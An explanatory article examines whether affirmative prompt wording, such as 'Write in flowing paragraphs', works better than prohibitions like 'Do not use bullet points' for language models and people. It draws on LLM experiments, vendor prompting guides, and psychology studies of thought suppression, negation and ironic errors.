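# Saying what to do instead of what not to do: does it stop instructions from priming the forbidden act?

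## The problem and the proposed remedy

An instruction that forbids an act usually has to name it, which can bring the act to the reader's mind. In a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, naming the act can make the unwanted words more likely to appear in the output. A common remedy is to state the wanted behaviour and leave out the unwanted one.

A user who wants prose from a chatbot that keeps answering in lists can write "Do not use bullet points" or "Write in flowing paragraphs". *Prompting best practices*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives nearly the same pair and recommends asking for paragraphs.

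Prohibitions do serve a purpose, though. Vander Linden pointed out in *A Corpus Study of Negative Imperatives in Natural Language Instructions* that most of the actions open to someone following instructions are wrong, so an instructor has to prescribe the right action and also prevent the others. People also use prohibitions in prompts, the texts that users and developers give to language models. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in software code, found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of them, although negative instructions made up only 7% of all the instructions.

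### Terms

The *forbidden act* is the behaviour, word or content the writer wants to prevent, in this case bullet points. A *prohibition* names the forbidden act and rules it out. An *affirmative instruction* states the desired behaviour without naming the forbidden act. A *combined instruction* rules out the forbidden act and also states the desired behaviour, as in "Do not use bullet points. Write in flowing paragraphs." The *substitute* is the specific alternative an instruction offers, in this case flowing paragraphs.

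The *baseline rate* is how often the forbidden act occurs when no instruction mentions it, and the *violation rate* is how often it occurs despite an instruction meant to prevent it. Baseline rates differ a good deal between models. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve language models for 1,000-word essays and counted headings, bullets, bold text and numbered lists. With no instruction about format, GPT-4.1 produced 6.27 of these per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 0.96 and GPT-5.4 produced none. A clean essay from GPT-5.4 after "Do not use bullet points" would therefore not show that the instruction had worked, because the model used no bullets without it.

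A *salience effect* occurs when mentioning a forbidden act makes it more likely or more available. The usual explanation is *priming*, in which encountering a word or idea makes it, and things related to it, easier to produce next. In a familiar example, telling people not to think of a white bear can bring one to mind.

### How an instruction reaches a language model's output

A language model produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character; Anthropic says Claude's tokens average about 3.5 English characters. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,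 gives the example of "Mary had a little", where the most likely next word is "lamb".

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the probability of token number *i* given every earlier token as $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$. The earlier tokens include the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the part of the answer that the model has already produced. They also include the instruction "Do not use bullet points", which, if it works, works by changing the probabilities of later tokens rather than by disabling bullets.

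Suppose that at the start of each new line the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a hyphen, which would open a bullet, and that the prohibition lowers this to 0.02. Even after this large reduction, an answer with thirty line breaks has about a 45% chance of containing at least one bullet, because the model could start one at each break.

Models follow instructions because developers train them further on many instructions paired with suitable responses, a stage that Jurafsky and Martin call instruction-tuning. A prohibition can affect the output in two opposite ways. It makes the forbidden act less likely because training has linked similar commands to answers without the act. But it also mentions the act, and words that have appeared once tend to become more probable. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this second effect without using a prohibition.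 They put a single random word, such as "Promotion", in front of an unrelated question, and the models gave that word a higher probability as the answer. The probability could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, though typically from a starting point between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. A word that goes from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 will still almost never appear, so a salience effect need not produce a violation.

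Including "Promotion" in the prompt raised the probability of "Promotion" in the answer. Any such effect would be less direct for "Do not use bullet points", because that instruction doesn't contain the hyphen that starts a bullet. It could raise the hyphen's probability only through a learned association between the words and the formatting, which an experiment on repeated tokens does not establish.

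*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a convenient measure. For a token *w*, a question *q* and some added text *c*, the effect of the added text is

$$\Delta = \log p(w \mid c, q) - \log p(w \mid q).$$

A positive Δ means the added text made the token more probable. But when *c* is a prohibition, Δ combines the effects of the command and the mention, so its sign shows only which effect is larger.

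### Why a prohibition fails

When bullets appear in spite of the prohibition, the salience effect is one suspect among several.

The reader may have missed the "not". Someone skimming a page can take in "bullet points" and miss the rest, so the prohibition works like a request. One way to check this is to compare prohibitions with actual requests, as Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model named a concept in 10.0% of outputs when it was absent from the prompt, 48.3% when it was requested and none when it was prohibited. The zero is hard to interpret because the paper also reports that its analyses of prohibitions excluded outputs that named the concept.

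*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) provides firmer evidence. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer ("The capital of France is ___"), with and without an order not to use that word. When the order worked on the words the model was most inclined to use, it lowered their probability by 0.90 on average, which would not have happened if the model had missed the "not".

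A model may break a prohibition because its habit of using the word is too strong. In Rana's data, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when its baseline probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programming. Regardless of format, models followed constraints that matched their default coding style more than 99% of the time, and followed constraints that went against it much less often. If habit is the cause, an affirmative instruction has to overcome it too.

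Habit and salience can both lead a model to write the forbidden word, but comparing the word's probability with and without the prohibition distinguishes them. Under a strong habit, the prohibition lowers the probability, but not enough, while a salience effect that outweighs the command raises it. Rana found both patterns in the 624 prompts where the model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word. The prohibition had raised the word's probability in 27% of them, lowered it by more than 0.1 in 40%, and barely changed it in the remaining third. It also raised the probability in 13% of the prompts where the model avoided the word. Priming seems to contribute to these failures, but most of them have some other explanation.

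The prohibition may also have offered no alternative. "Do not use bullet points" permits numbered lists, tables and strings of bold fragments, so a reader can obey it and still produce a page the user did not want. A reader with no other layout in mind may also return to bullets. *Compact Constraint Encoding* suggests that spelling out the steps of the alternative might improve compliance, but says this is untested. In people there is also reactance, in which a reader resents the ban and pushes against it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) lists this explanation alongside priming.

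### What the rewriting changes

Replacing "Do not use bullet points" with "Write in flowing paragraphs" removes the words "bullet points", removes the "not", and supplies an alternative. If bullets then become rarer, any of these changes could be responsible. Under the priming explanation, the gain comes from no longer mentioning bullets. If the prohibition failed because it offered no alternative, adding "Write in flowing paragraphs" while keeping the prohibition should bring the same gain. The replacement would also help a reader who overlooks negations, even if mentioning bullets did no harm.

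Affirmative wording can work much better than a prohibition even when priming is a poor explanation. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested two wordings of a rule for coding agents. One told the agent to add a certain comment to every function it added or changed, and the other told it never to add or change a function without that comment. Both mention the function and the desired comment, so the prohibition mentions nothing that the affirmative version leaves out. Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 71.6% of sessions with the affirmative wording and 17.3% with the prohibitive one. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 78.0% and 70.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study used only one sentence for each style, so the gap could be due to the particular prohibition tested and not to prohibitions in general.

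Affirmative and negative instructions can also differ in length and word order, which affect compliance too. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked nine models for answers of an exact length and varied only the phrasing. Compliance was 54.9% for a short affirmative instruction, 48.2% for a longer affirmative one, 36.7% for an affirmative one that put the number at the end, and 33.8% for an instruction to avoid any other number of words. The negative wording was therefore 21.1 points worse than the short affirmative wording, but only 2.9 points worse than the affirmative wording that ended in the number.

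### The four-condition comparison

To separate the effect of mentioning the forbidden act from that of suggesting a substitute, an experimenter has to vary the two independently. This requires four conditions, with the same questions and the same readers or model in each.

| Condition | Wording | Names the forbidden act? | Gives a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | (nothing about format) | No | No |
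| Prohibition | "Do not use bullet points." | Yes | No |
| Affirmative | "Write in flowing paragraphs." | No | Yes |
| Combined | "Do not use bullet points. Write in flowing paragraphs." | Yes | Yes |

Let N, P, A and C be the percentage of answers with bullets under no instruction, the prohibition, the affirmative instruction and the combined instruction. N is the baseline rate. The differences then measure the following:

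- N − P is what the prohibition achieves on balance. If it is negative, the prohibition has backfired in the full sense and the user would have done better to write nothing. A positive value does not rule out a salience effect, which may be there and be smaller than the effect of the command.
- N − A is what the substitute achieves alone, and N − C is what the two sentences achieve together.
- P − C is what the substitute adds when the prohibition is already there.
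- C − A is what the prohibition, mention included, does to an instruction that already has a substitute. A positive value means that naming bullets made things worse, and a negative value means that it helped.
- P − A is the gain from rewriting, the figure that a user sees after swapping one sentence for the other.

The gain from rewriting is the sum of two of the other differences:

$$P - A = (P - C) + (C - A).$$

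Suppose, for example, that two models both produce bullets in 20% of answers under the prohibition and 10% under the affirmative instruction, so that rewriting gains 10 points in each. In the first model, the combined instruction also gives 20%, so adding the substitute to the prohibition has no effect, and the whole gain comes from dropping the prohibition. In the second, the combined instruction gives 3%, so adding the substitute lowers the rate by 17 points, and then dropping the prohibition raises it by 7. An experiment with only the prohibition and the affirmative instruction could not tell these models apart, although the affirmative instruction works best for the first and the combined instruction for the second.

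Even C − A does not isolate priming. The combined instruction is longer than the affirmative one, and Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that extra length alone can reduce compliance. A useful control would prohibit something irrelevant, such as "Write in flowing paragraphs. Do not use emojis." Ramnauth and Scassellati used such a control, and the model named the concept at a rate of 12.3% with an unrelated prohibition, close to the 10.0% baseline. To measure the effect of the mention alone, an experimenter would need another condition that mentions bullet points without requesting or forbidding them.

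The comparison also needs a task on which some instructions fail. Freeburg's main experiment compared no instruction with a combined one, which began "Write in flowing prose paragraphs only" and then ruled out lists and other formatting. Eleven of the twelve models produced no formatting under the combined instruction, but two of those had produced none without it. A follow-up gave four of the models a plain prohibition, and they also produced no formatting. Since the prohibition alone eliminated formatting in those four models, adding a substitute could not improve the result. Freeburg also did not test an affirmative instruction alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the prohibition was needed.

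A ban can also make answers worse even when models never violate it. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested bans on commas, bullet points and other small features of style. The models obeyed most of these bans more than 90% of the time. Under the ban on bullet points, which also asked for flowing prose, three models' answers were 89% as long as their unrestricted answers but kept only 58% of the factual claims.

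## What prompting guides and older advice recommend

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all advise customers to describe the behaviour they want from a model, but their sample prompts usually keep the prohibition and add what to do instead. Their online guides don't give priming as a reason for this advice or cite any measurement of how well it works.

### Dropping the prohibition or adding a substitute

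Anthropic advises, "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do." Its example replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for prose, which removes the prohibition entirely. (Markdown uses typed symbols, such as asterisks and hashes, that software displays as bullets, bold text and headings.) Anthropic offers the tip as one of several ways to control formatting, not as a rule for every kind of instruction.

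A few lines further down, Anthropic gives a longer sample prompt for the same job. It begins with a request for clear, flowing prose in complete paragraphs, followed by a "DO NOT" against ordered and unordered lists, an instruction to work the items into sentences instead, and a "NEVER" against strings of very short bullet points. The sample combines positive and negative instructions, and it mentions lists and bullets several times.

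Anthropic published the short tip in August 2025 without the long sample. By November, its blog post *Prompt engineering best practices* paired the tip with a sample that contained "DO NOT". Anthropic doesn't explain the addition, but unlike the short tip, the sample allows lists when the items are truly discrete or when the user asks for one, and a rule with that exception has to mention lists.

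OpenAI words its advice a little differently: "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead." The word "just" implies that the prompt can keep the prohibition. In OpenAI's example, a support agent is helping a customer who can't log in. The weaker prompt includes "DO NOT ASK USERNAME OR PASSWORD. DO NOT REPEAT." In the better one, the agent should diagnose the problem, suggest a solution and refrain from asking about personal information. Instead of asking for details "such as username or password", it should refer the customer to a help page.

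The prompt OpenAI calls better still mentions the username and password and still rules them out. It adds a task and a substitute, puts the two items into a wider category, and removes the capital letters and the ban on repetition. OpenAI doesn't say how it decided that this prompt was better.

OpenAI's more recent pages still routinely include prohibitions. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* told developers to state both what the model should do and what it should never do. Its sample prompt for a coding assistant forbids Markdown formatting, then adds "just return the code as requested". The prohibition is close to the sentence that Anthropic recommends replacing, but OpenAI's sample also tells the model what to do instead.

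The newest of these guides, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, suggests a mostly affirmative prompt for a model that formats too heavily. The prompt makes clear, concise paragraphs the default and reserves lists for material that suits them. For a model that overuses stock phrases, the guide instead suggests a prompt that bans them by name, including "delve", "leverage" and "it's worth noting". OpenAI also recommends asking for plain language, but that request alone would not tell the model to avoid "delve" in particular. The ban would be bad advice if naming a word reliably made a model use it more, but OpenAI reports no test of the list and asks developers to evaluate the prompts on their own models.

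Google's documentation similarly offers a prompt template with a section for "Dos and don'ts". In its example, a maths tutor must not give a student the answer directly and should instead give hints at the next step. The documentation also recommends repeating such constraints at the end of the prompt, which means naming the forbidden act twice. Boonstra's *Prompt Engineering*, a Google whitepaper from February 2025, leans further towards affirmative wording and lists "Use Instructions over Constraints" among its best practices.

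### The reasons in the guides

Anthropic gives no specific reason for its formatting tip. It says generally that being specific about the desired output improves results, which suggests that the problem with "Do not use markdown" is that it doesn't say what to do instead. Anthropic calls its formatting tips particularly effective but gives no figures, although on the same page it cites internal evaluations when recommending one way of managing the model's thinking over another.

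Google is more explicit about what can go wrong. In a January 2026 guide to its Gemini 3 models, Google warned against broad negative instructions such as "do not infer" and "do not guess", because a model may apply them too widely and fail at basic logic, arithmetic, or combining facts from different parts of a document. Google's example is "What was the profit? Do not infer." If a document gives revenue and costs but no profit, the model has to subtract costs from revenue, and it may refuse if it takes the instruction literally.

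This is nearly the reverse of a salience effect. The model does less of the forbidden act than the writer wanted, because the writer forbade too much. Google recommends telling the model to calculate and deduce strictly from the text, and then forbidding outside information. This again combines a positive instruction with a prohibition, but the prohibition is narrower.

The same guide contains a sample prompt that tells the model "Do not assume or infer" from the facts provided, and Google still included that prompt in other documentation in July 2026. The sample is for tasks where the model should report facts exactly as they appear, so Google may want no inference there. A developer who reused it for the question about profit would run into the problem that Google describes.

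Google also warned that in complex requests Gemini 3 may drop negative constraints that come too early, and advised putting them last. But it gave the same warning about formatting requirements and word counts, so the problem isn't limited to prohibitions. Its July 2026 advice is less clear about placement. Google recommends putting essential behavioural constraints at the beginning of the prompt or in the standing instructions, but specific instructions at the end when the prompt includes a long document.

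Anthropic also recommends explaining a prohibition. It rates "NEVER use ellipses" as less effective than a version that says a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. The improved version still says "never use ellipses" and doesn't suggest what to use instead. Anthropic says Claude can generalise from the explanation, so it might also avoid other symbols that are hard to read aloud.

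The 2025 blog post does the same with bullet points. The weaker prompt is "NEVER use bullet points". In the stronger rewrite, the user prefers natural paragraphs to bullet points because prose is easier to read and bullet points feel too formal. The rewrite mentions bullet points twice instead of once. If mentioning them were the main problem, the rewrite should do worse, yet Anthropic recommends it. The rewrite also supplies a substitute, so it could work better even if the extra mention did some harm.

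The guides come closest to discussing priming in their advice on a prompt's formatting and examples. Anthropic says that a prompt's formatting may influence the answer's formatting, and that removing markdown from the prompt can reduce markdown in the output. This advice covers prompts that use markdown, not prompts that only mention it. In June 2026, Google's *Prompt design strategies* advised that examples of a pattern to follow work better than examples of a pattern to avoid. Its negative example is an instruction not to end haikus with a question, followed by a haiku that ends with one, and its positive example is an instruction to end haikus with an assertion, followed by a haiku that does so.

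A model that imitates the first haiku will break the instruction. The two prompts differ in both example and wording, so a better result from the second would be weak evidence about the effect of "Don't end haikus with a question" on its own. Google cited no test, and by July it had removed the passage from that part of the page.

### Prohibitions for hard boundaries

Two recent guides suggest when to use a prohibition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for true invariants, such as safety rules, required output fields and actions that should never happen. For matters of judgement, such as when to run another search, it recommends decision rules. In its example, the model should search again if a required fact is missing or the user asked for exhaustive coverage, but not just to improve the phrasing.

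OpenAI distinguishes absolute rules from conditional ones here. It groups "ALWAYS" with "NEVER", and the decision rule it recommends includes a "do not". It explains that older prompts often over-specified the process, which can add noise or lead to mechanical answers with a newer model. That is a reason for fewer rigid rules, whether affirmative or negative.

*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, September 2026) recommends affirmative instructions for standards of quality and prohibitions for hard boundaries. A writer who finds a "do not" that expresses only a preference about quality should turn it into a target that someone could check.

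Their reason is that a prohibition doesn't tell the model what to do instead. "Do not make the answer verbose", for example, doesn't specify how long the answer should be. They replace it with a request for three concise bullets of under twenty words each, with no preamble and no summary, though the last two requirements are themselves short prohibitions. Instead of "Do not hallucinate" (make things up), they suggest telling the model to use only the sources provided and to say "not enough information" when the evidence is missing.

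The guides list hard boundaries against inventing citations, exposing private data, changing files outside a permitted directory and running destructive commands without confirmation. The distinction between these prohibitions and the ones the guides recommend rewriting isn't always clear. An invented citation is a kind of hallucination, but the guides would rewrite "do not hallucinate" and keep "do not invent citations". A plausible explanation is that the second names a specific act, which a reviewer can recognise when it happens.

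Loweimi and colleagues say their tutorial is not a benchmarking study. They cite no experiments on whether affirmative instructions work better than negative ones, though they do cite experiments for some of their other advice, including a study of 162 personas that found no gain in accuracy from giving a model a role. They drew on guidance from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so their agreement with those companies isn't independent support for the advice to say what to do.

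Anthropic's practice fits the division fairly well. For software that handles payments, it recommends telling Claude never to send or release money itself, and instead to prepare the payment request and leave the release to a person. It adds that these instructions guide Claude but don't enforce anything, so Anthropic doesn't rely on either kind of wording for the most serious boundaries. If the model must never pay, the developer should give it no tool that can move money.

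### Older advice

People gave each other this advice long before they gave it to users of language models, and for several different reasons.

In the 1960s the American behaviour analyst Ogden Lindsley proposed what became known as the dead man's test: if a dead man can do it, it isn't behaviour. Teachers and therapists use the test to check the goals they set. "Does not shout out in class" fails, because a dead man never shouts out, while "raises a hand before speaking" passes. A teacher who wants to build up a behaviour by rewarding it needs an act to reward, and "does not shout out" doesn't name one.

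Lindsley's test doesn't exactly match the difference between affirmative and negative wording. "Sits still" contains no negative and names no forbidden act, but it also fails, because a dead man can do it. The test applies to the goal in the teacher's plan, which the pupil may never read, so it isn't evidence that hearing about shouting makes a child shout.

Schools also apply the idea to the rules that pupils read. Under Positive Behavioral Interventions and Supports, a framework common in American schools, staff choose a small number of positively stated expectations and teach them directly. A corridor rule becomes "Walk" instead of "No running". The main argument is again that the positive version gives pupils something to do instead, since a child who hears only "No running" may not know whether hopping or skipping is acceptable.

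William Strunk had a different concern when he advised writers to put statements in positive form in *The Elements of Style* (1918). He recommended "dishonest" over "not honest" and "forgot" over "did not remember", which makes sentences shorter and more direct. But "dishonest" brings dishonesty to mind at least as readily as "not honest" does. Strunk also argued that readers want to know what is the case and dislike hearing only what is not, which is closer to the argument about substitutes.

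The United States government's plain-language guidelines recommend positive statements because negatives, especially double negatives, are harder to understand. For example, "Do not submit the form unless you have signed it" is harder to follow than "Sign the form before you submit it". The guidelines still allow prohibitions, and recommend "must not" to state them clearly. Their reason for recommending positive statements would apply to language models only to the extent that models also have trouble with negatives.

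Sports coaching is the only field where priming is the usual reason for phrasing instructions positively. Coaches often warn one another, for example, that a golfer told "Don't hit it into the water" will think about the water and may then hit the ball into it. Unlike the arguments about substitutes and ease of reading, this one implies that a prohibition can be worse than saying nothing. Psychologists have tested that prediction in experiments.

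## What naming a forbidden act does to people

People who try not to think of something usually think of it anyway, though less often than people who are trying to think of it. Telling people to avoid an act can also make them more likely to do it, mainly when they are distracted or under pressure. But in many of these experiments, everyone got the same prohibition and only the pressure varied, so the results can't show whether telling people what to do instead would have worked better.

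### The white bear experiment

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, asked 34 students to sit alone and say whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. For five minutes, half of the students tried not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell each time they mentioned or thought of one. They then spent five minutes trying to think of a white bear, still ringing the bell each time. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

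The students who began by trying not to think about the bear still reported thinking about it 6.3 times on average, more than once a minute. When they then had to think about it, they reported it 22.1 times, compared with 16.4 for the students who had started by thinking about it. Psychologists call this later increase *rebound*.

The instruction to avoid the bear did suppress the thought, since 6.3 is well under half of 16.4. But the experiment had no baseline group that heard nothing about bears. Students talking freely would presumably almost never mention a white bear, in which case the instruction raised the number from near zero. Bullet points are different because a writer may already be using many of them before being told not to.

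Rebound also matters less for a rule that stays in force. The effect appeared only after the experimenters had lifted the ban and asked people to think the forbidden thought, but a rule about bullet points normally lasts until the writing is finished.

In the recordings, many students told themselves early on that they would think of something else, and this worked for as long as they kept talking about it. The bear nearly always came back to mind when they had finished a sentence or a thought and fallen silent. In a second experiment, students who had a specific thought to substitute showed less rebound.

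Wegner and colleagues doubted that reactance explained the rebound. If students resented instructions about what to think, those who first had to think of the bear should have been unusually good at avoiding it afterwards, but they weren't. *Taming the white bear* (2023) argues that reactance could still account for some failures while people are trying to suppress a thought, and reports that they did better when the experimenters reduced the pressures that provoke reactance.

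### Ironic process theory

Wegner later proposed that two mental processes work together whenever someone tries to keep a thought out of mind. *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) describes both.

1. The person makes a conscious, effortful search for something else to think about, perhaps by looking around the room.
2. An automatic, unconscious process keeps checking whether the white bear has come back, so that the person can start a new search if it has. To check for the bear, this monitor has to stay sensitive to it.
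3. Normally the search keeps the mind occupied and the monitor does no harm.
4. Mental load, such as hurrying, worrying or memorising a number, takes attention away from the search. The monitor needs little attention and carries on. It keeps priming the bear, and now there is less to crowd the bear out.

The theory is called ironic because the process that guards against a thought also makes the thought more likely. It predicts that a prohibition will backfire mainly when people are under mental load, and some of the evidence fits this well. In a word-association task, people under time pressure blurted out a word they were trying not to think about more often than a word they were trying to concentrate on. In other experiments, people named the colour of the ink in which a word appeared. Those holding a five-digit number in mind were slower when they were trying to suppress the word, apparently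 because its meaning caught their attention. This second result shows only that the word was more available, since nobody said it by mistake.

An experiment by Lane, Groisman and Ferreira, which Wegner also describes, is closer to the problem of instructing a writer. A speaker described an object, such as a triangle, to a listener who could not see a second, larger triangle nearby. Calling the object a "small triangle" gives away the hidden one, because "small" is no use to a listener who sees only one triangle. Speakers let this slip more often when the experimenters had asked them to keep the hidden object secret.

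The theory doesn't rule out the same problem with affirmative instructions. People who were concentrating on certain words under mental load became slower to name the colours of other words, which suggests that they too were monitoring for failure. Someone trying to write in paragraphs may therefore also be checking for lapses, but those lapses could take many forms, so the person seems less likely to keep bullet points in particular in mind.

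### How well the theory has held up

Wegner acknowledged that ironic effects are often small, that people usually control their thoughts successfully, and that experimenters often need artificial load or time pressure to produce the errors. Reviews support much of this. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street pooled controlled studies in a 2001 meta-analysis, also titled *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, and found a small to moderate rebound. Its size depended on which thought people suppressed and how researchers counted its occurrences.

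Earlier meta-analyses mostly found no increase in a thought while people were still suppressing it. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, tested Wegner's proposal that this increase depends on cognitive load. They found that the thought increased during suppression only when people were under load, but rebounded after suppression with or without load.

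Wang and colleagues count an effect as ironic only if people have a thought more often while suppressing it than other people do while deliberately concentrating on it. The students in 1987 kept thinking of bears during the ban, but they did not meet this definition, with 6.3 reports against 16.4 from students told to think of bears. So the lack of an ironic effect without cognitive load means that a prohibition normally produces the thought less often than a request does. It does not show whether a prohibition produces the thought more often than saying nothing would.

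Other reviewers trust the findings less. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, called them highly inconsistent and heavily influenced by how the experiments were run. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025) agrees that suppression works at the time, except under mental load. It also reports a later rebound in white bear studies, but warns that the rebound hasn't been replicated enough and that there is likely publication bias, where journals favour positive results.

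The same review contrasts these studies with "think/no-think" experiments, in which people learn pairs of items and then try to keep one item out of mind when they see the other. Healthy participants later remember the suppressed items less well, which is the reverse of rebound. *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023) likewise found no rebound in fears people had practised suppressing, even three months later. So suppression doesn't always backfire, but these experiments are a weaker guide to prohibitions because they show people a reminder of the unwanted item without naming the item.

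The reason load matters is also disputed. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (2024) points out that people who have to suppress a thought while remembering a number keep switching between two tasks, and that the switching itself could interrupt the suppression. If so, the thought could return without any monitor looking for it. Either way, people would find a prohibition harder to follow when they were busy.

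### How people understand "not left"

Ironic process theory is about people who keep trying to avoid something. Naming the forbidden act may have a simpler effect before readers even start trying to avoid it, because they may need to think of the act to understand the instruction.

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people understand negation. In the two-step model, someone who reads "not left" first thinks of left, then of what the phrase implies. In the fusion model, a reader with only two options can go straight from "not left" to "right".

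*Can We Prepare to Negate?* (Dudschig and Kaup, 2020) summarises an experiment the pair published in 2018, in which people pressed a left or right key in response to phrases such as "not left" and "now left". People took about 150 milliseconds longer to respond to the negative phrases, and the delay lasted until the end of the session. Recordings of electrical brain activity showed that after a negative phrase, people first began to prepare the wrong hand, then the activity reversed and they pressed the correct key.

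In 2020 Dudschig and Kaup tested whether advance warning of a negation would help people respond to it. Twenty adults saw the German word for "not" or "now", followed 100 to 1,500 milliseconds after it disappeared by the word for "left" or "right". They took 645 milliseconds to respond to negative phrases and made errors on 6.23% of those trials, compared with 525 milliseconds and 3.17% for affirmative phrases. A longer gap made people faster overall but did not significantly reduce the effect of negation. Dudschig and Kaup think this favours the two-step model, since people who could combine "not" and "left" in a single step should have been able to use the gap to prepare.

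The errors are harder to interpret than the brain recordings. With only two keys, any wrong press after "not left" is a press of the left key. The person may have been primed to press it, or may have lost track of the "not".

In a second experiment, crosses and ticks replaced "not" and "now", and arrows replaced the direction words. Negation still slowed people by 55 milliseconds but did not significantly increase their errors. Dudschig and Kaup suggest that verbal negation may be especially likely to trigger the forbidden response. The evidence for this is thin, because when they compared the two experiments directly, negation's effect on speed differed significantly between words and pictures, but its effect on errors did not.

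Children show a similar pattern. In *Negation Processing in Children with ADHD*, Dudschig, Kaup and colleagues (2021) gave the verbal task to 29 children with an average age of about eleven and a half. The children made more errors on negative trials than on affirmative ones (6.36% versus 3.66%) and took longer to respond (1,418 versus 1,233 milliseconds). The delay was larger among the twelve children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but the increase in errors was not.

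Unlike most of the others here, these experiments have a matched affirmative condition. "Now right" calls for the same key as "not left", and people followed it faster and more accurately. This is good evidence for using the affirmative wording when someone must act within a second or two and has only two choices. Isolating the harm done by the word "left" would also have required testing a combined phrase such as "not left but right".

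The first step also seems to pass quickly. Dudschig and Kaup describe an experiment by Kaup and colleagues in which people read sentences such as "The door is not closed". A second and a half later, they responded faster to a picture of an open door than to a picture of a closed one. Someone writing an essay has much longer than that to take in "Do not use bullet points", so this brief activation is unlikely to explain a bullet point on the second page.

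Readers can also take in a negation immediately when the context leads them to expect it, as when a sentence mentions proper equipment before saying that diving isn't very dangerous. A ban on bullet points might be easier to take in for the same reason if the writer has just used a lot of them. However, Dudschig and colleagues know of no evidence that context removes the difficulty of negated instructions.

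### Orders not to pay attention

*Don't pay attention to what you see!* (Maciuszek, 2013) reports three experiments in which one group read a mention of the forbidden thing but was not told to seek or avoid it.

In the first study, 80 students read part of a Lucky Luke comic after one of four introductions. One didn't mention a gangster in the story, one mentioned him, one told students to pay him special attention, and one told them not to pay attention to him. On a surprise test, students who had been told not to pay attention to the gangster answered questions about him better than those whose introduction left him out or only mentioned him, and about as well as those told to pay attention. The prohibition backfired in the full sense, and its effect went beyond that of mentioning him.

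The other two experiments, with 87 and 85 students, supported the second conclusion less clearly. Students saw first names from several countries on a screen, named the colour each was shown in, and later tried to recall the names. Some had received instructions about the Jewish names. The table gives the recall rate for those names.

| Instruction about the Jewish names | Second experiment | Third experiment |
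|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 25.0% |
| Mention only | 38.9% | 47.4% |
| "Do not pay attention" | 45.5% | 63.6% |
| "Pay attention" | 58.3% | 86.4% |

In both experiments, the prohibition raised recall more than the mention alone did, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, the mention raised recall by 17 points and the prohibition raised it by 24. In the third, the increases were 22 and 39 points. With about twenty students in each group, these figures give only a very rough estimate of how much of the prohibition's effect came from the mention.

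The order to pay attention slowed students' colour naming but the prohibition did not, so the forbidden names didn't noticeably distract them while they worked. Some students may have recalled the names at the end partly by thinking back to the instructions, a possibility Maciuszek also raises.

None of the three experiments tested an affirmative instruction, such as one to follow the hero of the comic, in place of the prohibition. They show that leaving out the prohibition would have helped, but not what an affirmative instruction would have added.

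### Errors of movement

*The Putt and the Pendulum* (Wegner, Ansfield and Pilloff, 1998) tested something very like the coaches' warning about golfers and water. In the pendulum experiment, one group tried to hold a weight on a string steady. Another group had the same task but was also told especially to avoid letting it swing along one axis. When people had a second mental task, such as counting backwards from 1,000 in threes, the weight swung along that axis more in the group told to avoid it.

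The experiment compares an affirmative instruction, "Hold it steady," with the same instruction plus a prohibition. This comparison matters most for deciding whether to drop a prohibition, and under load people did better with the affirmative instruction alone. Priming may not be the whole reason, because the prohibition added a second demand as well as naming the forbidden act.

In the putting experiment, novice golfers tried to stop the ball on a spot and not hit it past. They overshot more when they also had to remember a six-digit number. Across the experiments, ironic errors, in which people do what they are trying not to do, tended to be more evident when people could watch what they were doing. Wegner and his co-authors took this as support for a monitoring process.

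Later studies of sport often used anxiety as the mental load. Gorgulu (2019), in *Ironic or Overcompensation Effects of Motor Behaviour*, asked 32 experienced tennis players to serve into a target zone and to be careful not to hit the net or serve out. Each player made 20 serves under little pressure, then 20 in a competition for a new racquet. The average number of serves into the net or out rose from 4.46 to 5.37. The number that landed in the target zone did not change significantly, nor did the number that landed elsewhere in the service box.

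Every player heard the same instruction, so the increase of about one serve in twenty may have nothing to do with its wording. Nervous players might hit the net and serve out more often anyway. The competition also always came last, when players may have been tired.

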